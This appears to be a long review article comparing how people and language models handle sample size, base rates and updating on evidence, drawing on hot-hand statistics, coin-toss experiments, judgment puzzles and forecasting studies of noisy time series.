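| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

All eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them have a share to record. The average of those six shares is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%.

The tosses are independent. When all the tosses that follow a head are pooled together, there are eight, and four are heads. The average falls below a half because it gives each sequence equal weight, however many tosses the sequence contributes. The two heads that follow heads in HHH together get the same weight as the single tail that follows a head in HTT.

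The same bias appears when a researcher calculates each player's success rate after a streak and then averages the rates across players. The bias usually shrinks as the sequence gets longer, but it grows with the length of the streak. Over 100 shots, a player with a constant 50% chance will on average make only 35% of the shots that follow five hits in a row, so a player who makes 50% of those shots has done considerably better than expected by chance.

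When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, the original data showed significant streaks, and the effects were large. Removing the bias also reversed the conclusions of two replications. Players do seem to have hot spells, so fans and coaches were right to believe in them.

Fans may still react too strongly to a streak, or see one where there is none. Miller and Sanjurjo say that people's beliefs about the hot hand may be too strong or too weak. The correction also doesn't change the figures for Bird's free throws, because they come from pairs of throws, and each first throw has exactly one second throw to count. Those figures are not a very good test either, since a single hit is weak evidence that a player is hot. The students at the roulette wheel were still wrong to become more confident, because they were predicting a random device.

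The hot hand also makes the right estimate harder to calculate. The earlier formula assumes that a person's ability stays constant, so it gives every past try the same weight. If form comes and goes, recent tries predict the next one better than old tries do. A coach who gives extra weight to a player's last five shots may then be closer to the truth than the formula, and an observer who relies on the formula may wrongly call the coach's estimate an overreaction.

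The three-toss example may help to explain the gambler's fallacy. If someone watches many short runs of coin tosses and gives each run equal weight, however few tosses it contributes, heads will seem to follow heads less than half the time. Miller and Sanjurjo proposed in earlier work that such sample-size neglect helps the fallacy persist.

### Predicting people and predicting language models

Language models allow another comparison, because people and models can answer the same questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief that the model will get another question right. They call this the human generalization function.

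Participants first estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants kept their original estimate, so the researchers used a program to find pairs that were more likely to prompt a revision. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

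Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. A program trained on the judgments predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. This need not be a bias, because a wrong answer can be stronger evidence than a right one. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of easy questions right and a weak one gets 60%. A right answer multiplies the odds that the model is the strong one by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%), while a wrong answer multiplies the odds that it is the weak one by 4 (40% divided by 10%).

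All of these judgments were about language models. The comparison with people comes from a much smaller experiment on two tasks, high-school chemistry and logical deduction. Fifteen people gave 300 answers, and the researchers examined 585 pairs of questions. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) describes the two studies as if they were one, which makes the human comparison seem better supported than it is.

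In this smaller experiment, participants predicted other people's performance more accurately than models' performance. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, people usually did better than models. When participants expected a wrong answer, they were also correct more often about people. People's accuracy rose with participants' confidence, but models' accuracy followed it less closely.

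Participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which, so they can't have applied one rule to people and another to models. The same way of generalising worked better for people than for models, presumably because human skills are correlated in the way participants expected. Someone who can solve one logic puzzle can usually solve a very similar one. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the main study, correctly worked out one player's final position in a puzzle about soccer players swapping places, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

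Capable models can make this problem worse. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their performance matched what people would expect after seeing one answer. GPT-4 scored highest for users who would rely on a model they thought was more than 50% likely to be right, but lowest for users who required 99% confidence, because its good answers made people too sure that the next one would be right. These models are now several generations old, and people have had time to learn where newer ones tend to fail.

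Someone who judges a model too highly after one good answer may have given that answer the weight it would deserve if a person had written it. The error would then look like overreaction to a small sample but come from a mistaken prior belief about which abilities go together, so a warning about small samples would not correct it.

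## Whether language models use base rates and sample size

By 2024, the leading language models could solve the hospital problem, which most people get wrong. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models ten questions about beliefs, 100 times each. Three concerned sample size: the hospital problem, the post office problem and a problem about urns of beads. A fourth, Kahneman and Tversky's lawyers and engineers problem, tests whether people use base rates. The table shows how often the largest model in each of four families gave the correct answer.

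| Problem | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Post offices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Urns of beads | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lawyers and engineers | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the urn problem, a small urn holds 10 beads and a large one holds 100, with the same mix of red and green. You can make 9 draws from the small urn or 15 from the large one, putting each bead back before the next draw, and then guess which colour is more common. Because the beads go back, the urn's size doesn't matter, and 15 draws are better than 9. If 60% of the beads are red, red comes up more often than green in about 79% of samples of 15 and 73% of samples of 9. GPT-4 chose the small urn every time, as most people do, perhaps because 9 draws seem like a lot from an urn of 10.

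On the base-rate problem, Claude 3 Opus made the typical human error in 10% of its answers. The other 90% were also incorrect, but in ways that are not typical of people.

Across all ten questions, the four models in the table were about 41 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than their predecessors, and about 24 points more likely than smaller models of the same generation. All four avoided the gambler's fallacy every time.

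Fifteen of the sixteen figures in the table are exactly 0% or 100%, so asking a model the same question 100 times, unlike asking 100 people, reveals little more than asking once. Four questions are also a very small sample of what a model can do.

The sample-size problems also require only choosing between two samples, so a model or a person can answer all three correctly and still overreact to every sample.

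### Recalling a famous answer

A model may also answer the hospital problem correctly from memory. The problem appears in many textbooks and articles, usually with its solution, and language models learn from large amounts of such text. A model that has learned to follow "two hospitals, 45 births and 15 births" with "the smaller hospital" will give the right answer even if it can't solve a similar problem about something else.

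Recall could explain why GPT-4 solved the famous problem and failed the obscure one. But it can't explain all the results, because Llama 3 did the reverse with the post office and urn problems, and the other two models solved all three sample-size problems. Researchers can test for recall by changing a problem so that the remembered answer is wrong, as Kahneman and Tversky did when they reversed the hospital question, or by using random data that no textbook contains.

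The required format gave the models little chance to reason, because they had to write their choice before explaining it in fewer than 50 words.

The models in the table are now several generations old. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent Patterns of Probabilistic Reasoning in Humans and GPT-5*, compared a later model with people on the basic rules of probability. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100%, whereas people's often do not. It sometimes gave two events happening together a higher probability than one of them alone, which cannot be correct, but unlike some people, it never gave the pair a higher probability than each event alone. GPT-5's probabilities were therefore more consistent than people's, but consistent probabilities can still be based on the wrong base rate.

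*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, 2026) tested how language models update on new evidence in a range of problems. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they revised their beliefs within a conversation. They did far better when they could reason in writing and run code, and came close to the correct answer even in problems that have no exact formula.

If the evidence is too strong, a close match with Bayes' rule doesn't show that a model uses base rates. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats earlier human experiments on GPT-4o and Claude, using judgments about people such as a pilot who may be a man or a woman. It reports that both people and models came fairly close to the answers implied by their own stated priors. But in a related experiment, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the models gave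 the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. The correct answer is then 100% whatever the base rate, so a model that ignores the base rate will still get it right.

Telling a model to be careful has had mixed results. In Bini and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to think like a rational investor raised the share of correct answers to the belief questions by about 3 percentage points. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that warnings lowered accuracy by about 4 points on a set of judgment problems that included tests of base-rate neglect. They tested three older models, and the set also covered other errors, so the effect on base-rate problems alone may have been different.

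### The first few coin tosses

Randomly generated coin flips avoid the problem of recall and have a correct answer to compare a model's estimates with. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models flips of biased coins and measured the probability the models gave to heads on the next flip. The models often began with a skewed prior, favouring one side before seeing any flips. They then broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of their errors came from the prior rather than from how they updated it. The flips also influenced them more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

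This seems encouraging about how models update, but they gave less weight to older flips. Gupta and colleagues allowed for this with a discount factor, which multiplies the earlier counts before each new flip. According to Li and colleagues, the factor was below 1 in every model that Gupta's team studied. A factor of 0.95 would make even an endless record count as only 20 flips. Discounting is sensible if the coin's bias may have changed, as with a basketball player whose form varies, but it causes overreaction to recent flips if the bias stays the same.

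A wrong prior matters most when the sample is small. Li and colleagues measured it by giving models no past tosses, telling them only that the coin had an unknown, fixed probability of heads, and then showing them 16 tosses. An observer who considers every probability equally likely has a prior worth 2 observations. For the models' stated estimates, the prior was worth about 7 in Qwen3.8-27B, 8 in Qwen3-32B, 20 in Qwen3-8B and 887 in Llama-3.1-8B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that it learns in training.)

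Suppose 12 of the 16 tosses are heads. The observer with no view about the coin should estimate 72%. A prior centered on 50% and worth 7 observations gives an estimate of about 67%, one worth 20 gives 61%, and one worth 887 gives barely more than 50%. These models moved less than the observer would after a first small sample. Most coins are close to fair, so a strong prior is reasonable and this isn't necessarily underreaction. Llama's prior may also be weaker than it looks, since a general tendency to give answers closer to the middle of the scale would produce the same result.

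*BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 coin flips, one at a time, and asked them to predict the next flip after each. It treated the probability that a model would answer "heads" as the model's estimate of the coin's bias. By this measure, smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' estimates often moved too far toward 0% or 100%. But if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction for the next flip is always heads, so a larger model that almost always answers "heads" may be predicting well rather than overestimating the bias.

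### Sixty-four old tosses and sixteen new ones

The main experiment by Li and colleagues tests how readily models revise an existing estimate. It is the closest test so far to the situation of a manager who knows an employee's record and then sees a few new results, although it uses a coin. Each model was given 64 tosses, either listed one by one or summarised as counts, followed by 16 new tosses of which 4 or 12 were heads. In separate questions, the models estimated the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and the probability of heads on the next toss.

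These questions have the same correct answer, so the old tosses should have a weight of 64 in every case. The table shows the weight the models gave them when answering without written reasoning. A weight below 64 means overreaction to the new tosses, and a weight above 64 means underreaction.

| Model | Listed, next 100 tosses | Counts, next 100 tosses | Listed, next toss | Counts, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
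| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

(Gemma-3-27B rarely gave a usable answer to the question about 100 tosses.)

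When the old tosses were listed, every model overreacted. When the models were given counts, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3-235B clearly underreacted to the new tosses in some cases, and the three smallest models were close to correct on the question about 100 tosses. Models overreacted in most of the other cases. The new tosses should move the estimate a fifth of the way to their own rate of heads. They move it nearly two thirds of the way at a weight of 9 and only a tenth of the way at a weight of 151.

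The three largest models were fairly consistent on the question about the next toss, and they overreacted modestly. If the share of heads among the new tosses rises by 10 points, the estimate should rise by about 2 points, but theirs rose by 3.2 to 3.8. A model that began at 50% and then saw 12 heads in 16 tosses would end up at about 58% or 59% instead of 55%.

Li and colleagues also made a simpler comparison, since weights are somewhat abstract. They took pairs of cases in which a model gave nearly the same estimate after a list and after a summary of 64 tosses, then added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of the six models tested this way, the summary-based estimate moved between 1.6 and 2.2 times as far as the list-based one. In Qwen3.8-27B, the list-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far. Only Qwen3-32B moved both estimates by the same, correct amount, and only for one of the two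 questions.

The smaller models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, also came close to neglecting sample size. Li and colleagues raised the number of tosses in the summary from 8 to 64, which should have made the summary's weight eight times as large. On the question about the next 100 tosses, the weight rose from 21 to 72 in Gemma-3-12B and from 25 to 57 in Qwen3-8B, but fell from 71 to 52 in Llama-3.1-8B. The larger count therefore multiplied the weight by between 0.7 and 3.5. The most sensitive of these models had a γ, the power that describes partial neglect, of about 0.6, when the correct value is 1.

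On this question, the three models gave a summary of 8 tosses the weight of at least 21, so they underreacted to the new tosses that followed. Neglecting sample size can therefore lead a model to give too much weight to an old small sample as well as to a new one.

Larger models responded more to sample size. The same change in sample size multiplied the weight by about 5 in Qwen3-32B, which was still too little, and by about 15 in Qwen3.8-27B, which was too much.

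An average weight can also hide two different kinds of answer. After seeing a summary and then new tosses, Qwen3-235B ignored the new tosses and repeated the summary's percentage in 74% of its answers to the question about 100 tosses. Most of its other answers used the new tosses. Its average weight of 100 makes it look cautious, but very few of its individual answers may have been moderately cautious.

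### How the layout of the results affects their weight

Small differences in layout can turn overreaction into underreaction. Li and colleagues gave three models a list of 64 tosses and measured the probability each assigned to heads as the next item. When the 16 new tosses began on a new line, under the words "New observations of this coin", a 10-point rise in their share of heads raised this probability by 3.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 7.1 in Qwen3-8B and 7.6 in Qwen3.8-27B. The correct rise is about 2 points. When the same 16 tosses continued the old list, the rises were 0, 0.8 and 1.8 points.

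So part of the overreaction comes from presenting the results as a separate batch. The format of the new results also matters. In several models, 16 new tosses stated as counts moved the estimate about twice as far as the same tosses written out one by one. An experimenter who gives a model "2 successes in 5 tries" may therefore see more overreaction than one who lists the five results.

Li and colleagues suggest that these models work out the weight of the evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running total, so anything that changes the text can change the weight. To test this, they prevented Llama-3.1-8B from using the first 48 of 64 tosses when it processed the later text and the question. The model had already processed those tosses along with the rest of the list, so a stored total might have survived. But the weight of the list fell from 14 observations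 to 4. This fits their explanation, although the model could still have a stored total that it can't use without the original tosses.

### Writing out the counts

If the problem is the lack of a running total, writing one down should help. It did for the three models that reasoned in writing, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B. Without this step, they gave the list of 64 tosses a weight of 17 to 30 and the summary a weight of 16 to 107. With it, both weights were between 58 and 67.

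After seeing new tosses, each model added the old and new counts in at least 94% of its written calculations, as a careful person would. For example, Qwen3-32B added 7 heads in the first 16 tosses to 4 in the next 16, got 11 in 32, and answered 34%.

Counting was the weak point. Final answers matched the true totals in only 64% to 79% of cases after a list of 64 tosses, compared with at least 94% after a summary. But the errors could be small, as when the model counted 26 heads instead of 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. A slightly wrong total is much less harmful than having no total and treating 64 tosses as if they were 20.

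Counting also makes responses long. For a list of 64 old tosses followed by 16 new ones, the median response was between about 1,900 and 11,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). With the summary, it was less than half as long.

Li and colleagues also tested three leading commercial models, which did much better than most of the open ones.

| Model | Weight of 64 listed tosses | Weight of 64 tosses given as counts |
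|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 67 to 72 | 39 to 49 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58 to 59 | 59 to 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 |

GPT-6 Sol handled the list almost correctly but overreacted to new tosses after a summary. At a weight of 39, the new tosses moved its estimate 29% of the way to their own rate instead of the correct 20%. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to correct in both cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Claude's reasoning can't be switched off and it reasoned before 98% of its answers, usually briefly. The researchers switched off reasoning in the other two, though Gemini still reasoned before 5% of its answers.

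Models overreact to coin tosses mostly when they answer without reasoning, and the best recent models have largely overcome this. The open models in the earlier table are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model will weigh coin tosses when given time to reason.

### A rate without a count

A base rate often comes without a number of observations. A manager may know that workers at the firm succeed 70% of the time on average, but not that this average should count as much as 20 observations. Someone has to decide how much weight the average deserves before adding up counts can help.

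Li and colleagues ran a similar test. They told models that a source had reported a coin's probability of heads, and that the source's earlier reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. The models then saw 16 new tosses. When asked about the next toss, the six smaller open models gave the report as much weight as 4 to 54 tosses. When asked about the next 100 tosses, five of them gave it as much weight as 11 to 288 tosses, and the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, didn't revise the reported rate at all.

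When the models reasoned in writing, their answers varied because they had to choose how to treat the source. Qwen3.8-27B used the tosses alone in about half of its calculations. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the chance that the source was right. Qwen3.5-122B often combined the reported rate with the new tosses according to the source's accuracy.

The commercial models gave the report a weight of only 0.7 to 2.1 observations. Giving a report so little weight can be right when the evidence contradicts it, so this is not necessarily extreme base-rate neglect. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time reports a 75% chance of heads, and only 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads. If every probability is equally likely when the source is wrong, Bayes' rule gives only about a 1% chance that the source was right. If the source had reported 25%, the same tosses would support it, and the estimate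 should stay close to 25%.

An average for a group of workers, by contrast, describes the group rather than any one worker, so a newcomer who does badly does not show that the average was wrong. A model that gave the firm's average the weight of only one or two observations would therefore overreact badly to a newcomer's first few results. The coin experiments show why good results with counts may not carry over to base rates, though they don't show that models would overreact in this way.

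### When models prefer the larger group

Few experiments give people and models the same evidence. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) did so in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, testing 100 people per task and nine models 100 times each. In one task, participants read 39 statements about how animals from two communities behaved. The larger community had 18 good actions and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so both records were 69% good. Participants then chose a teammate from one community. In a similar task, participants chose one of two companies to invest in. The larger company had 16 positive reports and 8 negative ones, and the smaller had 8 positive and 4 negative.

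| Participants | Chose the smaller community | Chose the smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% |

Mai and colleagues treat anything below 50% as a sign of an illusory pattern, because both groups have the same share of good reports. They conclude that models are more prone to such illusions than people.

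Three controls tested four of the models. When both groups had the same number of statements and the same share of good ones, the models usually chose each group about half the time. When the groups had about the same number of statements but one had a better record, the models mostly preferred that one. When the larger group had a slightly worse record, the models still tended to choose it. GPT-5.2, for example, chose the smaller community 31% of the time, though 69% of its actions were good, compared with 67% for the larger one.

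The controls show that the number of statements affects the models' choices, but this isn't necessarily a mistake. An observer who begins with no view about either community should estimate that the one with 18 good actions and 8 bad behaves well 68% of the time, and the one with 9 good and 4 bad 67% of the time, because estimates from smaller samples should shrink more toward 50%. The larger community is therefore a slightly better choice. Since participants had to choose one, even this small difference would justify choosing the larger community every time.

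A similar argument applies when the larger group has the worse record. Suppose an observer starts at 50% and gives this belief the weight of 10 observations. Seeing 16 good actions and 8 bad then leads to an estimate of about 62%, and seeing 9 good and 4 bad leads to about 61%. But an observer who expects most communities to behave well more than 69% of the time should prefer the group with the smaller sample, because that sample lowers the estimate less.

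The models may therefore have been using sample size, while people largely ignored it. Or the models may have favoured the group with more good statements, without considering how reliable the samples were. A test in which most statements about both groups were bad could help to distinguish these explanations, but none of the three controls included one. In such a test, a judge who starts at 50% should choose the smaller group, while a judge who only counts good statements would still choose the larger one.

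When models reasoned step by step, they chose the smaller groups more often, though still less often than people did. They may have calculated the two percentages, found them equal, and treated the choice as a tie. If so, writing out the calculation led them to ignore sample size, although with the coins it had led them to take it into account.

Another task by Mai and colleagues gives better evidence that models read too much into weak evidence. People and models rated how likely two events were to be connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". In one story, a surge of emails came shortly before a decision about a promotion. People's ratings averaged 4.3 and the models' averaged 5.4. GPT-5.2 gave 6.2, almost as high as the 7.0 it gave when the stories included direct evidence of a connection. It gave only 2.6 when the order of events counted against a connection, so it could tell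 strong evidence from contrary evidence but treated suggestive evidence as nearly conclusive.

Nobody can calculate the correct rating for such a story, so the gap between models and people is more informative than the distance from 4. The models may also have assumed that someone who writes a story about emails and a promotion intends them to be connected. People may assume this too, but perhaps less strongly.

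### Trials and forecasts

Models have sometimes reacted cautiously to testimony and news, which are often the forms evidence takes outside the laboratory. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* includes an experiment with transcripts from London's central criminal court. Models played the court and revised their belief in the defendant's guilt as they read more of the evidence. When the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with those given by Bayes' rule.

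But a correlation can't show whether a model shifts its beliefs too far or not far enough, because a model that always shifted them twice as far as it should could still have a high correlation. The "correct" beliefs also depended on another model's ratings of how strong the evidence was, although people largely agreed with those ratings.

Forecasts of real events provide some evidence of underreaction. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had models forecast events that people were also betting on in prediction markets. The models received the market prices along with other sources, and most stayed close to those prices. But for events that did happen, they usually gave lower probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities close to certainty, even when the market did.

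Looking only at events that happened makes cautious forecasts seem worse than they are. Suppose the market gives each event in a set a 90% chance, a model gives each an 80% chance, and 80% of them happen. The model's forecasts match the actual rate, but the market's look better for every event that happened. The comparison also uses only the final forecasts, so it doesn't measure how far new information moved them.

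A more direct method is to record a model's forecast before and after it receives new information. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) sets out such a test and compares the models with human forecasters. The information postdates the models' training data, so they couldn't already have learned it. The researchers suggest that models tend to treat the news as background rather than as evidence that should change a probability, which would make them update too little.

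A language model can be too cautious about news and still overreact to coin tosses. A model that avoids answers near 0% and 100% will seem to underreact when the evidence is strong. This habit doesn't change how the model weighs pieces of evidence against each other, so the same model could give new tosses too much weight relative to old ones and still be too cautious about an almost certain event. People similarly overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones.

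News can also make a model overreact. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) is about how more news can make models' forecasts less accurate. One of its prompts includes a reminder that most questions of the kind the model is forecasting turn out "no", and that news coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will happen. Several articles repeating the same rumour may amount to only one piece of evidence, and a model that counts them separately will overreact even if it weighs each article correctly.

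## Forecasting from a noisy series, by people and by models

Most of the experiments so far tested either people or language models. Economists have given both the same forecasting task, in which participants see a run of past numbers and predict the next ones. The numbers follow a simple rule:

next value = ρ × latest value + random shock

The persistence, ρ, is the share of the latest value that carries over to the next one. If ρ is 0.6 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 30 for the next value and 18 for the one after that. If ρ is 1, the series is a random walk, and the best forecast is the latest value. If ρ is 0, the latest value has no effect on the next, and the best forecast is always the long-run average, which is zero in this version of the rule.

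A worker whose ability stays the same while luck changes from month to month produces a series with a ρ of 0 that varies around the worker's own average, while a player with a hot hand produces one with a ρ above 0. But participants saw only unlabelled numbers, so we can learn little from the experiments about whether people or models treat human performance as a special case.

### How people use the latest value

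For *Overreaction in Expectations* (2021), Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues recruited 207 people online and randomly gave each of them a series with one of six levels of persistence. The shocks had a standard deviation of 20. Participants saw 40 past values on a chart and then played 40 rounds. In each round they forecast the next two values, then saw the actual value of the first. They knew only that the numbers came from a "stable random process", and they earned more for accurate forecasts. On average they spent about ten seconds on each round.

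To measure overreaction, Afrouzi and colleagues calculated how much forecasts of the next value rose for each one-unit increase in the latest value. This is the persistence implied by the forecasts, and for a correct forecaster it equals ρ, the actual persistence of the series.

| True persistence | Persistence implied by people's forecasts | Share of the latest value mistaken for the long-run average |
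|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.99 | – |

People overreacted to the latest value in every series except the random walk, and most when ρ was 0. In that series, a latest value of 40 raised their forecast by about 18 points. Someone who knew that ρ was 0 but had to estimate the average from 40 past values would have raised it by one point. People gave the 39 earlier values a combined evidence weight of about 1.2 observations.

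The last column of the table follows from the explanation that Afrouzi and colleagues propose. A forecaster has to combine the latest value with the long-run average:

forecast = ρ × latest value + (1 − ρ) × long-run average

The latest value comes to mind more easily than the earlier ones, so people let it influence their estimate of the average. If they know ρ, the table implies that they set the average at about half the latest value. This matters most when ρ is low, because the forecast then depends mainly on the average.

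Overreaction fell when the researchers drew a red line at zero on the screen and when participants had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before making a forecast. Both results support this explanation. Overreaction was also stronger in forecasts further ahead, as the explanation predicts. If ρ is 0.8, the latest value should have a weight of only 0.33 in a forecast five steps ahead, but someone who sets the average at half the latest value gives that value a weight of 0.66. If people had simply overestimated ρ, their overreaction should have faded in forecasts further ahead.

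People might also have overreacted because they did not know what kind of series they were forecasting. Afrouzi and colleagues tested this with 204 engineering and computer science students at MIT. Telling them the form of the rule that generated the series, but not the value of ρ, made no clear difference.

Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, gave students at Osaka University the exact rule that generated the values, including all its numbers. In one condition, each value was 75 plus a random shock, so the correct forecast was always 75. Students had to pass a quiz on the rule before starting. Their forecasts still varied, and when they raised their forecast for one value by 10 points, they raised their forecast for the next by about 6. A wrong prior is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had stated the correct one. Some students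 may have been trying to predict the shocks, which is impossible.

### The regression of errors on revisions

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true ρ or everything a forecaster has seen, so economists often use another test that needs only the forecasts and the outcomes. Participants in these experiments forecast almost every value twice, first two steps ahead and then one step ahead. The revision is the second forecast minus the first, and the error is the actual value minus the second forecast.

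Suppose someone forecasts 5 for a round, then sees a high value and raises the forecast to 25. The actual value is 19, so the revision is +20 and the error, actual minus forecast, is −6. If this is typical, a regression of errors on revisions has a slope of −6/20, or −0.3, meaning people overshoot by 3 points for every 10 points of revision. A negative slope is the usual sign of overreaction, and a positive slope is a sign of underreaction.

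Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied this test to individual professional forecasts of 22 economic and financial series. The slopes were generally negative, and more negative for less persistent series. Afrouzi and colleagues found the same relation to persistence in their experiment. In Duffy and colleagues' similar experiment, the slope was −0.681 when ρ was 0 and −0.384 when ρ was 0.6.

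### Qwen3-32B as a participant

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave the task to Qwen3-32B, one of the models from the coin-toss experiments. They used the same six levels of persistence and the same shock size as Afrouzi and colleagues. The model received the past values as a list of numbers and predicted how much the series would change over the next one and two steps.

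The slope was negative at every level of persistence, ranging from −0.456 when ρ was 0 to −0.260 when ρ was 1. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model overreacts as people do, and most strongly when persistence is low. The Osaka students seem to overreact more than Qwen when ρ is 0 (−0.681 against −0.456) and about equally when ρ is 0.6 (−0.384 against −0.362). But the students knew the exact rule, and comparing slopes has a more basic problem.

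### Whether noise could produce the same slopes

As Afrouzi and colleagues point out, random noise in the forecasts can make the slope negative by itself. The revision and the error both depend on the second forecast. If that forecast is 10 points too high by chance, the revision is 10 points too high and the error is 10 points too low, so the two move in opposite directions even if the forecaster has not overreacted.

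The problem is worst when ρ is 0. The actual value is then unrelated to either forecast, and if the two forecasts vary by the same amount, the slope is exactly −0.5. Someone whose forecasts stray from zero by about a point gets the same slope as someone whose forecasts stray by 20.

We can see how much noise could explain by imagining a forecaster who understands the series perfectly but answers with a realistic next value instead of the best forecast. If ρ is 0.6 and the latest value is 50, this forecaster starts from the correct answer of 30 and adds a random shock of the usual size. A language model might do something similar, because its training rewards plausible continuations of text. The forecaster's slope would be −1/(2 + 2ρ²). The table compares that slope with Qwen's slopes and with those of someone who always repeats the latest value, which is extreme overreaction unless ρ is 1.

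| Persistence | Qwen3-32B | Correct forecasts plus realistic noise | Always repeating the latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.481 | −0.400 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.431 | −0.300 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.368 | −0.200 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.305 | −0.100 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.250 | 0 |

Noise alone would produce slopes close to Qwen's at every level of persistence, and it also reproduces the steeper slopes for less persistent series. Repeating the latest value fits Qwen's slopes much worse when persistence is high. In a random walk, the latest value is the best forecast, so repeating it gives a slope of zero. Qwen's slope of −0.260 in a random walk must therefore come from something else, such as noise or a habit of chasing trends. Expecting about 40% of the latest movement to happen again would produce the same slope.

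Qwen's forecasts were poor. When ρ was 0, they should hardly have varied, but their standard deviation was 18.9, almost as large as that of the series. We can't tell from this why they varied, because both imaginary forecasters in the table would also produce forecasts that vary as much as the series does.

Gao and colleagues set the model to choose its most likely next token every time, so the noise can't have come from random sampling. But a model's answers can still vary erratically from one list of numbers to the next for reasons unrelated to the latest value.

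The human slopes have the same weakness, but the implied persistence in the first table is good evidence that people overreact to the latest value. Noise in the forecasts doesn't bias that measure, because it compares forecasts with past values and uses each forecast only once. The slopes are much weaker evidence that Qwen overreacts, and they can't establish whether people or the model overreact more.

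### Larger and smaller models

Bini and colleagues, whose questions the previous section described, also ran a version of this experiment with the six of their twelve models that could read charts. The models saw 40 past values on a chart and forecast future values over five rounds. Forecasts from the three smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) implied too much persistence, as people's do. Those from the three larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) implied about the right amount.

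This seems to conflict with Qwen's results, but the two studies measured different things. A model that adds noise to correct forecasts will have the right implied persistence and a clearly negative slope. So the larger models in Bini's experiment might also have had negative slopes, and Qwen's implied persistence might have been about right.

If the models really did behave differently, size is one possible reason. Qwen3-32B is probably much smaller than GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. But Qwen3-32B is also newer, and newer models have often outperformed larger, older ones. Bini and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem. They treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but it came out later and differs from it in more than size.

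The format is a less likely reason. A model can only estimate values from a chart but can calculate exactly from a list of numbers, so the list should have given Qwen an advantage. But a chart makes it easy to see that a series keeps returning to zero, while a model given a list has to work this out from 40 separate figures. The human participants saw charts, so Bini and colleagues' version is closer to the original in this respect.

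The wording of the question could matter more. Bini and colleagues asked for future values, while Gao and colleagues asked for changes from the latest value. Suppose ρ is 0 and the latest value is 40. The correct forecast is 0, so the correct change is −40. A model that shrinks its answers towards zero might predict a change of only −20. That implies a forecast of 20, which looks like overreaction with an implied persistence of 0.5. If the same model forecast the value directly, the shrinkage would move its answer towards the correct forecast of 0.

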